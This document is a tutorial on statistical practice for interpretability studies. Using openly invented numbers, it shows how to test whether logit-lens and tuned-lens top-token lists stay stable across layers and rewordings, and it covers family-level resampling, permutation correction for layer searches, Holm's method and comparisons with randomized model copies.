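
Suppose a 32-layer model answers 40 questions, each in five wordings. All the numbers in this example are invented. For a question about the capital of Australia, the logit lens gives these lists at layer 28 (treating each name as one token):

| Wording | Top five tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, the, Australia |
| 2 | Canberra, Sydney, the, Melbourne, Perth |
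| 3 | Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, the, Brisbane |
| 4 | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Australia, located |
| 5 | Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, Perth, Brisbane |

Six of the ten pairs share four tokens and four share three, so the average overlap is 0.72. The top token matches in only four of the ten pairs, an agreement of 0.4. For wording 3, the final list, at layer 32, is "Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth". It has the same top token as the list at layer 28, and the overlap between the two lists is 0.8.

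The same calculation for all 40 questions gives:

| Top tokens of the five wordings at layer 28 | Agreement | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.0 | 26 |
| Four against one | 0.6 | 6 |
| Three against two | 0.4 | 8 |

The mean of 0.82 describes none of the questions well, because most have perfect agreement and a minority are clearly split. Means can also hide changes in which items score highest. In the study of feature explanations by van der Ben and colleagues, the mean score on one measure stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but stable differences between features accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variance.

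Reporting the whole distribution is therefore better. To measure depth, one can also plot the layer at which the final top token enters the top five and stays there, as Gupta and colleagues did for several rank thresholds. This measure is unaffected by swaps within the top five.

### One family, one observation

The 40 questions supply 400 pairs of wordings, but not 400 independent observations. If a question is easy, all ten of its pairs will probably agree. Neighbouring layers add even less, because each state contains most of the one before it. The unit is the family, and confidence intervals should come from resampling whole families:

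```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 40 families at random, with replacement
    keep all wordings, controls and layers of each drawn family
    recompute the final statistic
interval = middle 95% of the recomputed values
```

The difference is easy to see in the invented data:

| What counts as an observation | Number | 95% interval for the mean of 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 40 | 0.74–0.90 |
| Pair of wordings | 400 | 0.78–0.86 |
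| Pair at each of eight layers, if all give the same result | 3,200 | 0.81–0.83 |

The last interval is about six times too narrow, although the eight layers have added no information at all.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for this inflation, the design effect. If a family contributes n observations with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is larger than under independence by a factor of

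```
1 + ρ · (n − 1)
```

Here the factor is about 4.4 and n = 10, so ρ is about 0.38. The 400 pairs carry as much information as roughly 90 independent ones.

The size of the correction varies a lot in real evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10 per cent on another. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11 to 27 per cent but never changed the order of the models. In *Silent Dissent*, the 54 cases behind one result involved only 18 intermediate entities, and resampling entities widened the interval from 0.78–0.92 to 0.67–0.92.

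Forty families is a small sample. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for this kind of standard error, which tends to be too small with fewer clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. With the spread in this example, getting an interval of ±0.05 would take about 100 families.

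Adding wordings to each family usually helps less. Miller works through a similar case with repeated answers to the same question. Six answers per question cut the variance by 5/9, but even an unlimited number would cut it by only 2/3, because the differences between questions remain.

### Correcting for a search over layers

If a researcher tests 32 layers and reports the best one, chance alone can produce a good result. With 32 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false positive is 81 per cent. The true probability is lower because neighbouring layers are similar, but the number of layers alone is not enough to calculate it.

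The simplest solution is to fix the layers in advance. If the search is part of the question, the researcher can compare the best layer with the best layer that chance would produce. Let d(q, l) be the overlap between wordings of question q at layer l, minus the overlap with the different question:

```
t(l) = mean of d(q, l) over q / (standard deviation over q / √40)
observed = largest t(l) over all layers

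repeat B = 9,999 times:
    give each question a random sign, + or −
    multiply d(q, l) by that sign at every layer
    record the largest t(l)

p = (1 + number of recorded values ≥ observed) / (B + 1)
```

Each question keeps the same sign at all layers, which preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) explain in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* that flipping signs is valid only if the errors are independent between units and symmetric around zero.

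*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026), a study of how Mistral-7B represents demographic groups, applied this method to a search over the model's 32 layers. The 240 test items came from 12 pairs of groups, so Robbani flipped signs by pair and tried all 4,096 combinations. Treating the items as independent would have made the p-values several times too small.

The same study also shows that picking the best of many attention heads can produce a sizable correlation by chance. Robbani repeatedly shuffled the group labels, which removed any real relationship, and picked the best of 1,024 heads each time. In one search out of twenty, the best head's correlation was above a cutoff of 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group.

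Anyone who tries three values of k and two lenses must take the maximum over all combinations of layer, k and lens. Alternatively, they can choose the settings on half of the families and test them on the other half.

For a small number of planned tests, a simple correction such as Holm's is enough. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can apply Holm's method and resample whole clusters.

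### Controls and untrained copies

These are the invented average overlaps for layers 24 to 31, the range fixed in advance:

| Each list compared with | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| the same prompt's final list | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| the same prompt's next layer | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| other wordings | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| a trivial edit | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| reversed meaning | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| a different question | 0.42 | 0.43 |

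For the logit lens, the relative similarity between wordings is (0.66 − 0.42)/(0.90 − 0.42) = 0.50. The reversed prompts score 0.10 on the same scale, so the lists depend more on what the question means than on the words it contains.

The next comparison is with copies of the model that have random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that found "responses" to photographs in a dead fish. It recommends repeating the whole analysis on B randomized networks and computing

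```
p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)
```

Comparing a model with 20 randomized networks can give a p-value as low as 0.048, and using 100 can give 0.0099. This comparison can overturn a result that looks secure. In one experiment, simple classifiers could tell positive from negative film reviews using any layer of the language model BERT, with accuracy well above chance. But they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomized copies of the model.

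Suppose that 9 of 20 untrained copies have a depth overlap of at least 0.84. Then p = 10/21 = 0.48, which is no evidence that training made the lists more stable across depth. This result is plausible, since random updates may be too small to displace the leading tokens. Now suppose that the untrained copies also have an overlap of about 0.80 between wordings, higher than the trained model's 0.66. If all the prompts end in the same word, an untrained network can return nearly the same list for all of them, including the different question, so the higher overlap would not mean that the untrained copies recognize paraphrases better. The fair comparison is how much the overlap between wordings exceeds the overlap with the different question. This difference is 0.24 in the trained model and, in this example, at most 0.03 in the untrained copies, which gives p = 1/21 = 0.048.

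*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) explains that a difference between two effects needs a direct test. Lioubashevski and colleagues tested trained and untrained GPT-2 XL separately, each against shuffled values, which does not show whether training raises strict tau. With a single untrained copy, the formula above cannot give a p-value below 0.5, so a direct test would need more random copies. It should also resample whole articles, because many of the study's tokens came from the same text.

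Randomizing only part of the model can narrow down the cause. If a researcher randomizes only the weights of layers 25 to 32, the states up to layer 24 stay the same, so the comparison shows whether the learned weights of the last eight layers help preserve the list. For claims about the order in which places in the list settle, the random-walk null is a better match than either kind of randomization.

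### The verdict on the invented data

The depth part of the claim passes. With the logit lens, resampling families gives an interval of 0.80 to 0.87 for the overlap with the final list, which is above the threshold of 0.75. The tuned lens scores higher. The wording part fails because the relative similarity is 0.50, with an interval of 0.40 to 0.60, well below 0.8.

In five of the 14 questions with split top tokens, the disagreeing tokens are within 0.2 of each other, the tie threshold from step 2, so these are near ties. The other nine are real disagreements. For example, on the capital of Australia, "Canberra" leads by 1.4 with the first wording, but "Sydney" leads by 0.9 with the third.

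The hidden state turns by a median of 31 degrees between layers 28 and 32, even for prompts whose top-k list stays exactly the same, so the computation continues while the list is stable.

A fair report of this result would be, "From layer 24 on, the top five tokens for a given prompt mostly stay the same, about as much as they do in untrained copies of the model. For 9 of 40 questions, rewording the question changes the leading token at layer 28, and the difference is too large to be a near tie."

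### What each outcome permits

| Result | What one can conclude |
|---|---|
| Stable in depth, but not across wordings | Each wording settles on its own answer. The ranking belongs to the prompt, not the question. |
| Changes with depth, but agrees across wordings at each layer | The wordings follow a shared path through the same candidates. Stopping early would give a different list. |
| Stable in depth and across wordings, and well above the different question | The list depends on the question and has settled over the tested layers. |
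| Just as similar for different questions | The lens, the format or common tokens may be producing the list. |
| Stable under one lens only | The result is about the lens. |
| Just as stable in untrained copies | The result is no evidence of anything the model has learned. |
| Stable list, moving state | The readout is stable, and nothing more. |
| Unstable only where margins are small | The tokens are nearly tied, and their order means little. |

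Several rows can apply at once, as they do in the invented example. Each row holds only for the layers tested. This matters most for a shared path, because two wordings can share a path up to one layer and diverge after it. In the counting task from *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, the two wordings that agreed on 10 before layer 26 still led to different answers, even though the feed-forward block at that layer pushed in the same direction for both.

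Whether a result appears under one lens only also depends on which lenses the researcher chose. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) used several lenses to rank attention heads. The trained lenses agreed with one another at every model size, but the logit lens agreed with them less in larger models. Comparing two trained lenses is therefore a weaker check than comparing a trained lens with a fixed one, such as the logit lens.
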